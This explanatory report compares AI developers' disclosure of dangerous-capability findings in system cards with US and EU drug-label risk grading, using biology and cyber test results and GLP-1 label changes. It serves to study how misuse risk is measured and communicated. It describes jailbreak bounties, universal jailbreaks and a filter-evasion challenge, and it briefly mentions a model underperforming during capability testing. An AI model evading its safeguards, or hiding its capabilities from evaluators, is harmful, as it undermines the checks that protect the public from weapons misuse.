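# How AI developers can disclose partial misuse risk, and what drug safety labeling teaches

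## What dangerous-capability tests show and who reads the results

Developers of large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons or through cyberattacks. They publish the results, called dangerous-capability findings, in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse: training the model to refuse, filters that block harmful exchanges, account checks, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) against theft. The evidence is usually partial, yet regulators, companies and ordinary users have to make decisions based on it. Drug makers and drug regulators have long faced a similar problem, because a medicine goes on sale before anyone knows all its harms. In the United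 States, they deal with it by grading the warnings on the label.

A typical finding appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the next capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. To cross the next one, a model would have to replace the rare experts a team needs to develop a novel weapon.

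Anthropic states its finding more firmly in the summary than in later pages, so people who read only the summary come away with a stronger claim. In the summary, it states that the model has the lower capability, which it calls CB-1. Thirteen pages later, it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold. It adds that this model is more capable than predecessors it had "conservatively" treated as passing. After the automated tests, it concludes that the model "may cross" that threshold. It rates the risk of catastrophe that remains with safeguards in place as low but not negligible.

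Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help a would-be weapon maker, though it had not shown that the model would. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5, the model before Fable 5.2, stayed below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones. It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and again placed the model below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but asked what higher number would have changed it.

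### What each kind of test measures

Question benchmarks are the easiest tests to run. On a set of virology questions with images, the 5.1 model scored 0.58, where human experts average 0.221. Anthropic ran its biological tests on Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, and partly on an earlier version without refusal training. The lead over experts is less alarming than it looks because earlier models had one too. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed a score of 0.397 on the same benchmark for Claude Sonnet 3.7, nearly twice the expert average, and it kept that model under its lighter protections because it saw little potential for catastrophe in it. A benchmark on which even the weaker models beat the experts can track a trend, but it cannot show whether a novice would make any progress with the model's help.

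In expert probing, which developers call red teaming, specialists work with the model on a harmful project and rate how much it helped. Anthropic's raters used a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, nobody can tell whether the third chemist had bad luck, used the model poorly, or rated it accurately. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, accepts that the model is probably below the higher threshold, but objects that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of this finding.

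Uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm. They compare how well people do at a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model. In a trial that Anthropic ran with Claude Opus 4, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' rubric, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. That is 2.53 times the control score, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. But the margin of error, taken at face value, gives a range of about 2.0 to 3.0 times, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. Every participant also made critical errors. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, a stronger model, and reused the old figure. Such trials are rare. When the Future of Life Institute,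 a nonprofit, compared seven developers in July 2025, only Anthropic had a human uplift trial to report, and its groups had eight to ten people each.

Tests that score written plans may not predict how people perform in a laboratory. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) instead had 153 novices attempt a chain of three tasks in a laboratory. Four of 77 completed the chain with a language model, and five of 76 did so without one. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a model that cuts success to about a quarter and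 with one that multiplies it by about two and a half. The study found no significant effect on the main result, but this doesn't show that the model gives no help. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, those with the model did better at one task, growing cells (80% against 63%). Studies on a computer are easier to run but also have small samples. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) drew on cohorts of 10 and 47 people, some of whom already had experience in testing language models.

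In safeguard tests, testers assume that the model could help with misuse and try to get past whatever stops it. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method of evading the filters that works across a whole field of questions. More than a hundred hackers were active in an average month between May 2025 and February 2026. They work on eight set questions, using a system Anthropic has configured for them, which may differ from the one in use. Testing the filters also gives no information about channels where they are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), reports that the biological filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

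Results also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do, which specialists call elicitation. In one design task, Anthropic gave the model two hours and up to a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The outside reviewers estimate that the human contestants had two to ten times the resources, so the model's score may be too low. Even the version without refusal training occasionally refused or underperformed. Scores can also be too high. Anthropic intends to retire one automated DNA-design test because it can pass designs that would not work in a living cell.

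### From a test result to residual misuse risk

Residual misuse risk is the risk of deliberate harmful use that remains once safeguards are in place. Four factors make it up, and a rough formula for the extra harm to expect in a year is

R = N × s × Δ × H

where N is the number of capable attempts, s the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, Δ the added chance of success because of the model, and H the harm from a success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their models of cyberattacks from much the same pieces: attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success, damage. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and the formula shows why. Take invented numbers: 50 attempts a year, a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards and 2 percentage points of added success give 0.05 extra successes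 a year, or one in twenty years. If there are 500 attempts instead, the figure is one every two years, and not a single test result has changed.

The formula oversimplifies in one respect, because its factors move together. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) treat a safeguard mainly as something that makes misuse take longer. If evading the filters takes longer than a novice is willing to spend, the novice gives up, so s and N fall together. But a helpful model may tempt people who would otherwise never have tried.

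Before release, developers can measure two of the factors, both imperfectly. They use uplift trials and expert probing to estimate Δ, but these rely on stand-in tasks. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) names the obstacles to better measurement in biology: uncertain data, conditions that vary from place to place, and the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires. Developers use safeguard tests to estimate s, but the attackers are hired or volunteers. They can't measure N before release because nobody has yet had the chance to misuse the model. Afterwards, they see only the attempts they detect, such as the cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). Estimates of H come from history and judgement because no one can measure it by experiment.

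Much of the uncertainty comes from the unmeasured factors. When Murray and colleagues surveyed nine security experts, their estimates of quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modeled the whole chain with six parameters. If a model raised the share of science graduates able to make a dangerous virus by ten percentage points and could also help them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, before any new safeguards. But the 90% interval around the 1% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals the central estimate without such a model. Even a clear capability result is therefore consistent with either almost no change in risk or a very large one.

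### What a clean test record proves

A safeguard test may end with no failures even when the true failure rate is above zero. If harmful requests get through at a true rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits this formula, called the rule of three, to Hanley and recommends it for samples above 30 to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. A thousand trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3%. For ten trials without a failure, such as one by each member of a ten-person panel, the exact formula gives 26%.

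Even that bound makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, because it describes a single try by someone who resembles the testers. If the true rate were 0.3%, a person who made a thousand independent tries would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers do better than that because they drop what fails, refine what partly works and share what succeeds. One universal jailbreak can raise the rate from near zero to near one for everyone who learns of it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors also disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Clymer and colleagues therefore have testers record how long each evasion takes, rather than count failures, and keep them working after release because the pool of adversaries grows. A count of zero is still worth publishing, as long as the developer states how many trials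 there were, who made them and how hard they tried.

### The readers and their decisions

The same finding reaches people who must use it for different decisions. They can react more strongly than the evidence warrants, which is a false alarm, or less strongly, which is complacency. Their reaction should be judged by the evidence available at the time, so a sound precaution does not become a false alarm just because a year passes without an attack.

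| Reader | Decision | False alarm | Complacency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Accept the safeguards, demand more evidence, or restrict the model | Restricting a model whose safeguards already keep the risk low | Taking "below the threshold" as clearance and leaving the safeguards unexamined |
| Businesses building on the model | Whether to adopt it, and which checks to add | Dropping it, or blocking harmless work, over a risk their product does not touch | Opening it to all customers on the assumption that the developer has dealt with misuse |
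| The public | Whether to use it, and which rules to support | Giving up a useful tool for fear of an attack that it makes hardly more likely | Dismissing the risk because nothing has happened yet |
| Journalists | What to put in the headline, and how much doubt to keep | Presenting possible help as a working weapon | Leaving the finding out because the developer calls the risk low |

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, then cut those blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. Whether the original block was a false alarm is debatable, since the company knew less at launch, but either way it hurt biology firms that needed the model in the meantime.

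Journalists are a small but important audience because most of the public will never open a system card. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 described scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) kept the uncertainty in its headline. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) also kept it, describing misuse that "could have supported" such weapons. Leong's headline, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026), left out that uncertainty. Earlier that year, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) led with the crimes and gave the company's risk rating, low but not negligible, further down.

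People who want to misuse a model can also read its system card. A detailed account of where the safeguards failed would help them decide whether an attempt is worth the trouble and which model to try. CSIS would have developers disclose enough about methods and limits for an auditor, but no instructions that would enable misuse. Any format for reporting these findings has to meet that constraint, which drug labels do not face in the same form.

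People disagree about what format developers should use to disclose risk. Some think developers should sort models into predefined risk categories that trigger safeguards. Others want a written judgement of overall risk that weighs capability, safeguards and likely attackers together. A third group thinks developers should publish a standard evidence report for specialists and a short label for everyone else.

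## How a drug label grades a risk

A US drug label uses all three ideas to some extent: fixed levels of risk, expert judgement about where each risk belongs, and a short version printed above a long one. The label is a technical document about a prescription drug. The company writes it for doctors and pharmacists, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Its present format comes from FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006), a rule the agency proposed in December 2000.

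A drug label presents risks at four levels. Section 201.57 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) sets the legal test for each. FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), a guidance document that does not bind companies, explains how the agency applies the tests.

| Level | What belongs there | Evidence that the drug is the cause |
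|---|---|---|
| Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit | A well-established causal link; for a harm nobody has yet seen with the drug, pharmacology that makes it highly likely or animal data that raise substantial concern |
| Boxed warning | Contraindications and serious warnings, particularly about death or serious injury | No causal test of its own; ordinarily clinical data, though serious toxicity in animals can be enough |
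| Warnings and Precautions | Reactions that are serious, or that otherwise matter for prescribing or for managing the patient | Reasonable evidence of a causal association, short of proof |
| Adverse reactions | Undesirable effects reasonably associated with the drug, including minor ones | Some basis to believe that the drug caused the effect |

The adverse reactions section has the lowest threshold for inclusion, but it still excludes events that merely happened during treatment, such as a trial participant breaking a leg while skiing. For effects seen in trials, the company must normally print the rate beside the rate in the comparison group, so that readers can subtract, for example, the rate of headaches on placebo. A separate list covers effects discovered through reports made after the drug went on sale, because such reports don't reliably show how often a harm occurs.

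A company must add a risk to Warnings and Precautions "as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association", without waiting for proof. The FDA lists seven factors to consider: how often people report the event, whether it is more common on the drug than in the trial's control group, whether it is more common at higher doses, whether it fits the drug's pharmacology, whether its timing fits with the drug being the cause, whether it stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when they restart it, and whether related drugs cause it. The agency doesn't weight these factors or set a minimum score, so two careful reviewers could disagree.

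Sometimes a company has to warn of a reaction that nobody has yet seen. If a drug strongly disturbs the heart's electrical cycle in a way known to set off a dangerous rhythm, the FDA wants the label to warn of that rhythm before the first case. The label should generally acknowledge that the reaction is predicted. Findings of dangerous capabilities in AI models most resemble this kind of warning, because testers also predict a harm from what the product can do, before anyone has recorded it.

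Contraindications need firmer evidence because they rule out a use. A company must not list theoretical risks, and it must print "None" if it knows of no contraindications. A contraindication usually applies to a particular group, such as pregnant women or people taking another drug that interacts dangerously with the labeled one.

A boxed warning uses a few bold lines to emphasize a contraindication or warning that the label describes in more detail further down. The FDA ordinarily uses one when a harm is so serious in proportion to the benefit that a doctor must weigh it before prescribing, when careful use can prevent or reduce a serious harm, or when the agency approved the drug only with limits on its distribution or use. A boxed warning is not itself a contraindication, so a doctor may still prescribe the drug (*Boxed Warnings and Other FDA Communication Tools*). Boxed warnings are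 also common. In *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) counted 626 drugs that carry one.

### What decides the level

The FDA judges how serious a side effect is relative to the disease being treated. Nausea or hair loss may need a warning on a hay fever drug but not on a cancer drug, because cancer patients have far more to gain from treatment and expect worse side effects.

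The strength of the evidence also matters, but the most prominent warning need not have the strongest evidence. GLP-1 drugs, such as Ozempic and Wegovy, treat diabetes and obesity by mimicking a gut hormone. Bindel and Seifert note that the class has a boxed warning about a type of thyroid tumor. The warning is based on tumors in rats and mice, and it is uncertain whether the drugs cause them in people. The box means that the FDA wants every prescriber to think about the risk first, even though the risk is not certain.

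How strongly a label warns depends a lot on what the reader can do about the risk. Clopidogrel, a drug against blood clots, works poorly in people who have inherited two faulty copies of a certain gene. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* (Rajendran, Kondampati and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the boxed warnings for common drugs. Doctors can test for the gene and choose another medicine. The asthma drug montelukast got a boxed warning in March 2020 for psychiatric effects, including suicidal thoughts, although there was little new data. Safer alternatives existed, so doctors could act on the warning with little downside for many patients.

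A doctor can do little with a level alone, so the FDA also advises companies on wording. Under Warnings and Precautions, it asks for a numerical estimate of the risk where one exists and matters to the decision, the patients most at risk, and the steps that would reduce the harm. Companies should state their uncertainty about causes and rates. The agency rejects "use with caution" as uninformative, and "rare" and "frequent" because they have no agreed meaning. It suggests defined ranges, such as less than 1 in 500. By that standard, Anthropic would need to give at least a range when it rates the remaining catastrophic risk from Fable 5.1 as low but not negligible. The FDA also tells companies to bold no more than a sentence or two in a subsection, because too much emphasis loses its effect.

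### One label for several readers

The label opens with the Highlights, a summary for busy prescribers. The Highlights must fit on half a page, not counting any boxed warning, which can take up at most 20 lines there. They begin with a fixed sentence stating that they do not include everything needed to use the drug safely. References to the full text carry a section number, so a doctor can go straight from a one-line warning to the evidence and advice behind it. Such a number would have directed readers of the Fable 5.1 summary to the less certain wording thirteen pages later.

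The Highlights also include a list of recent major changes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company must list each substantive change to the boxed warning, approved uses, dosage, contraindications, or Warnings and Precautions, with the month and year, and keep it listed for at least a year. The list excludes changes to the adverse reactions section, which keeps it short. A doctor who has prescribed the drug for a decade can quickly see what is new.

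The full text follows the Highlights and begins with the boxed warning, before it states what the drug is for. With certain drugs, the pharmacist also gives patients a Medication Guide, a separate leaflet in plain language. The FDA requires one when the leaflet could help prevent serious harm, when a serious risk might change a patient's decision to take the drug, or when the drug works only if patients follow the directions closely.

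For a few drugs, even the strongest label warning is not enough. The FDA can then require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety program that may restrict who can prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. Thalidomide, for example, treats a blood cancer but causes severe birth defects. Only certified doctors and pharmacies may supply it, and a patient who could become pregnant must first have a negative pregnancy test. These restrictions protect even people who never read the warning. In AI, safeguards correspond to such restrictions, and the system card corresponds to the label.

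### Who writes the label and who can change it

The company drafts the label and must keep it up to date. If it learns of a new risk, it proposes a change to the FDA without waiting for the agency to ask, as the agency's staff manual allows (FDA, 2019). Until 2007, when a company resisted a change, the agency could do little but negotiate, often at length. That year, Congress gave it the power to order safety changes to labels.

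The FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders* sets out the procedure. The agency sends the company a letter about the new safety information, and the company has 30 days to submit revised wording or explain why the label should stay as it is. If they disagree, they have 30 days to discuss the change, which the FDA can extend, and the agency then has 15 days to issue an order. It can also issue an order if the company doesn't answer. Orders are rare, probably because companies gain little by fighting a change that the FDA can impose within months. The agency's list shows six since the start of 2018, the latest from March 2026.

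Labels need such a procedure because trials before approval miss many risks. Rajendran and colleagues traced 78% of the boxed warnings they studied to evidence gathered after the drug went on sale.

### How Europe marks frequency and newness

European regulators use frequency words too, but they define each one with a number. In the list of side effects, "very common" means at least 1 in 10 people who take the drug. "Common" means from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10, "uncommon" from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, and "rare" from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000. "Very rare" means fewer than 1 in 10,000. The company writes "not known" when it can't estimate the frequency from the available data. Readers may still take a word to mean a different frequency than the regulator intends.

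The European Union also marks medicines that regulators have little experience with, using an inverted black triangle on the product information. The triangle means that regulators are monitoring the medicine more closely than usual, mostly because it contains a new active substance or because they approved it on condition that the company supply more data. A medicine normally keeps the triangle for five years. The triangle does not mean that a medicine is dangerous, and a medicine with it may well be safer than an old one without it. AI models seldom stay current long enough to lose such a mark. Anthropic, for example, released the successor to Fable 5.1 after ten weeks.

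### Two changes to the GLP-1 labels in 2026

On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked companies to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior from three weight-loss drugs, Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound. The warning had appeared under Warnings and Precautions since each drug was approved. The FDA (2026) explained that it was based on reports about various older weight-loss medicines. GLP-1 drugs approved for diabetes had no such warning, so in effect it depended on what a drug was for, not on how it acted in the body. Semaglutide carried the warning when sold as Wegovy but not when sold as Ozempic.

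The FDA began investigating in July 2023, after reports of suicidal thoughts among people on GLP-1 drugs. A preliminary review in January 2024 found no link. But the individual trials had very few cases, and the FDA acknowledged that it could not rule out a small risk, according to Deccan Herald's *US FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight loss drugs* (2026). The agency then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, of whom 60,338 had taken a GLP-1 drug. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior, anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis.

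The FDA also compared insurance claims for 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes drug. Intentional self-harm was no more likely with the GLP-1 drugs. This evidence is less direct for the three labels, which concern weight loss, because everyone in the claims study had diabetes. The FDA found the same result among those who also had obesity, and the pooled trials further reduce this limitation.

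On November 9, the FDA (2026) required the makers of all GLP-1 drugs to describe a "potential increased risk" of non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy (NAION) under Warnings and Precautions on their labels. This rare condition damages the optic nerve and can cause sudden, painless and sometimes permanent loss of vision in one eye.

Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) traces the suspicion to a July 2024 study of patients who had seen eye-nerve specialists at a single academic institution. Among those with diabetes, the rate of NAION was 4.28 times as high with semaglutide as with other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 11.29). Among those with overweight or obesity, it was 7.64 times as high (2.21 to 26.36). Both intervals were very wide. The FDA saw several limitations in the study but judged that the question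 deserved more research.

So it pooled 126 randomized trials with 134,253 patients and found only 15 probable cases, ten among people on GLP-1 drugs and five among people on placebo. The rate was 6.4 cases per 100,000 person-years (one person followed for one year) in the GLP-1 group and 3.8 in the comparison groups. The difference could easily be due to chance. If the drugs had no effect on the eye, at least ten of the 15 cases would still fall in the GLP-1 group about a quarter of the time, given how long each group was followed.

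Health records provided a larger sample, but the results were mixed. In the FDA's Sentinel network, which draws on data from routine care, there were 30 to 32 cases of NAION per 100,000 person-years with GLP-1 drugs, 31 with SGLT2 inhibitors and 26 with DPP-4 inhibitors, a third type of diabetes drug. After adjustment, the rate with GLP-1 drugs was 1.43 times the rate with DPP-4 inhibitors (95% interval 1.02 to 2.01). It was 1.19 times the rate with SGLT2 inhibitors, but the interval of 0.91 to 1.54 is consistent with no difference. Animal data revealed no mechanism. Individual case reports were hard to interpret because diabetes, high blood pressure and sleep apnea, all common among people who take these drugs, may themselves raise the risk of NAION. However, the more rigorous published studies consistently found an increase with GLP-1 drugs in people with diabetes.

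How large the risk appears depends heavily on how it is stated. In the FDA's pooled trials, the rate with GLP-1 drugs was about 1.7 times the comparison rate. *Association Between GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Ischemic Optic Neuropathy*, which combined 15 studies of more than 1.5 million patients, gives almost the same relative figure, an odds ratio of 1.70. But the absolute figures differ much more. The trials imply one extra case for about every 38,000 years of treatment, while the combined studies imply one for about every 2,700 patients. This is partly because the first figure counts years of treatment and the second counts patients, who may take the drug for several years.

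This difficulty remains under the European frequency bands. The European Medicines Agency classed NAION as a very rare side effect of semaglutide in June 2025. The yearly rate in the FDA's trials would also count as very rare, but the Sentinel rate, about 3 in 10,000 a year, would count as rare.

Warnings and Precautions is a reasonable place for the eye risk. Losing the sight of an eye is serious, and the evidence for a causal link is reasonable but not conclusive. Patients and doctors can also act on a warning. Patients should report sudden vision loss at once, and doctors should refer them to an eye specialist and consider stopping the drug. A contraindication would need a well-established causal link. A boxed warning would be hard to justify under the 2011 guidance, because the extra cases are few relative to the drugs' benefits and nobody has shown how to prevent them.

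A week later, even a publication for prescribers dropped the FDA's careful wording. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) announced a warning about "a risk" of NAION, without the word "potential". It said it was unclear how the drugs increase that risk, which implies that they do increase it. It also printed the Sentinel rates as counts of events (32, 31 and 26), so a reader would think the whole study had found 89 cases.

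Adding a warning is easier than removing one. The suicide warning was added to Saxenda's label in 2014 because of experience with other drugs, and removing it took about eleven years and data on more than two million people. Boxed warnings are also rarely removed. Among 225 entries for new, revised or removed boxes between January 2015 and January 2024, Rajendran and colleagues counted 65 new warnings and nine removals, and found no proper rules for removing a box. A risk can stay on the label after its box is removed. When the heart drug propranolol lost its box in 2021, the warning about chest pain after suddenly stopping the drug moved to Warnings and Precautions.

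## The case for risk categories that trigger safeguards

Supporters of risk categories want developers to assign AI models levels roughly like those on drug labels. The developer places the model at a named level and applies the safeguards it has promised for that level. A regulator or customer can then rely on the level and its safeguards instead of having to interpret a virology score. OpenAI describes its own scheme as two clear thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments".

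The levels usually describe what a model can do, because that is easier to test than how much harm it will cause. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these capability thresholds have become the most common kind for biological risk. Developers can instead set thresholds for an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds measure risk less directly. In the formula for residual misuse risk, they mainly help estimate Δ, the added chance of success, and are of little help in estimating the number of attackers.

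### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels in each of three areas. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of threat. By severe harm, OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are badly hurt, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

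| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
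| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |
| What OpenAI promises | Security controls; in biology and cybersecurity, also safeguards against misuse before release | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices relative to the tools they had in 2021, so a model can be rated High even if rival models already offer the same help. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. It must first judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

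OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test, but no single score decides the level. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results together with any other evidence, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on 17 November with the models Astra and Sol, rates both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for self-improvement. On 18 November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported all these ratings correctly in a few lines. Reporters find it much harder to condense a long, hedged finding. But a newcomer could easily mistake "High" for the top level. It is the lower of OpenAI's two levels, because the company dropped "low" and "medium" in 2025.

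The scheme has already led OpenAI to slow down. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Anthropic, however, saw no need for a pause with its own most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

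Still, OpenAI's framework promises a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so anyone who had relied on it would have expected more than a slowdown. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that those safeguards were missing. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some development continued under the stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI may have handled the risk well, but nobody could have predicted these steps from the level alone.

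### Classifying a model before the evidence is clear

A developer that uses risk categories must choose one for each model, even when the model's risk is uncertain. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4. That level was for models that could significantly help people with basic training in science or engineering obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) extends the level to models for which the company has not ruled this out. Anthropic called its decision "precautionary and provisional". In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined whether the company's tests supported the decision.

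The case for such precaution rests on a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the loss that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate work they block. The safeguards are worth having when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is 50 times the cost. The developer should then switch on the safeguards once p exceeds 2%. If it waited for proof, it would leave the model unprotected while p rose from 2% to nearly 100%.

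The safeguards Anthropic switched on included filters that run during conversations, monitoring afterwards, and rewards for outsiders who report ways around the filters. Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the filters in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The filters in Anthropic's products were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to evade.

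The same arithmetic shows the drawback of a precautionary label. If a developer applies the label whenever p exceeds 2%, readers who see only the label can't tell a probability of 3% from one of 99%. The difference hardly matters to a regulator who wants to know whether the safeguards are on, but it matters a great deal to a journalist describing what the model can do or a health official deciding how urgently to prepare for an attack.

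OpenAI has described its biology ratings with less doubt over time. In 2025, it "decided to treat" the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High and that laboratory studies might change this conclusion, but the introduction to the same chapter states that Astra "reaches" the High level. In November, OpenAI wrote that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold, even though scores on the tests for that level had fallen slightly, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

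The evidence for GPT-6 Astra was less decisive than "reaches" suggests. The model beat the indicative threshold on three of four tests. On one of these, it scored 63%, short of the required 80%, and passed only because OpenAI also counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. Counting refusals is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model that won't answer, but it gives an upper bound on what the model knows. OpenAI suspects that this test and another of the three have become too easy to be useful. On the third, the virology benchmark, even Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that Anthropic kept under lighter protections, would have beaten OpenAI's threshold of 31%.

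A developer can keep the risk level and still state how sure it is that a model meets it. OpenAI did so for Astra's cyber rating, which went from "cannot rule out" in August to "meets" in September. The FDA similarly chose the words "potential increased risk" for the GLP-1 labels.

### Differences within a level

Models at the same risk level can differ in ability and in how well their safeguards work. OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in both biology and cybersecurity, but tailored the safeguards to each model. A customer can't tell from the level exactly which safeguards a model has.

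Outside tests have found that models differ widely in how often they refuse high-risk prompts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave models a mix of harmless and high-risk biology prompts. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. Sol responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts, so its safeguards seldom interfered with legitimate work.

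SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a flaw that no capability rating could have revealed. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup layer. The capability rating would have been High with or without the fix, because it describes the model's ability.

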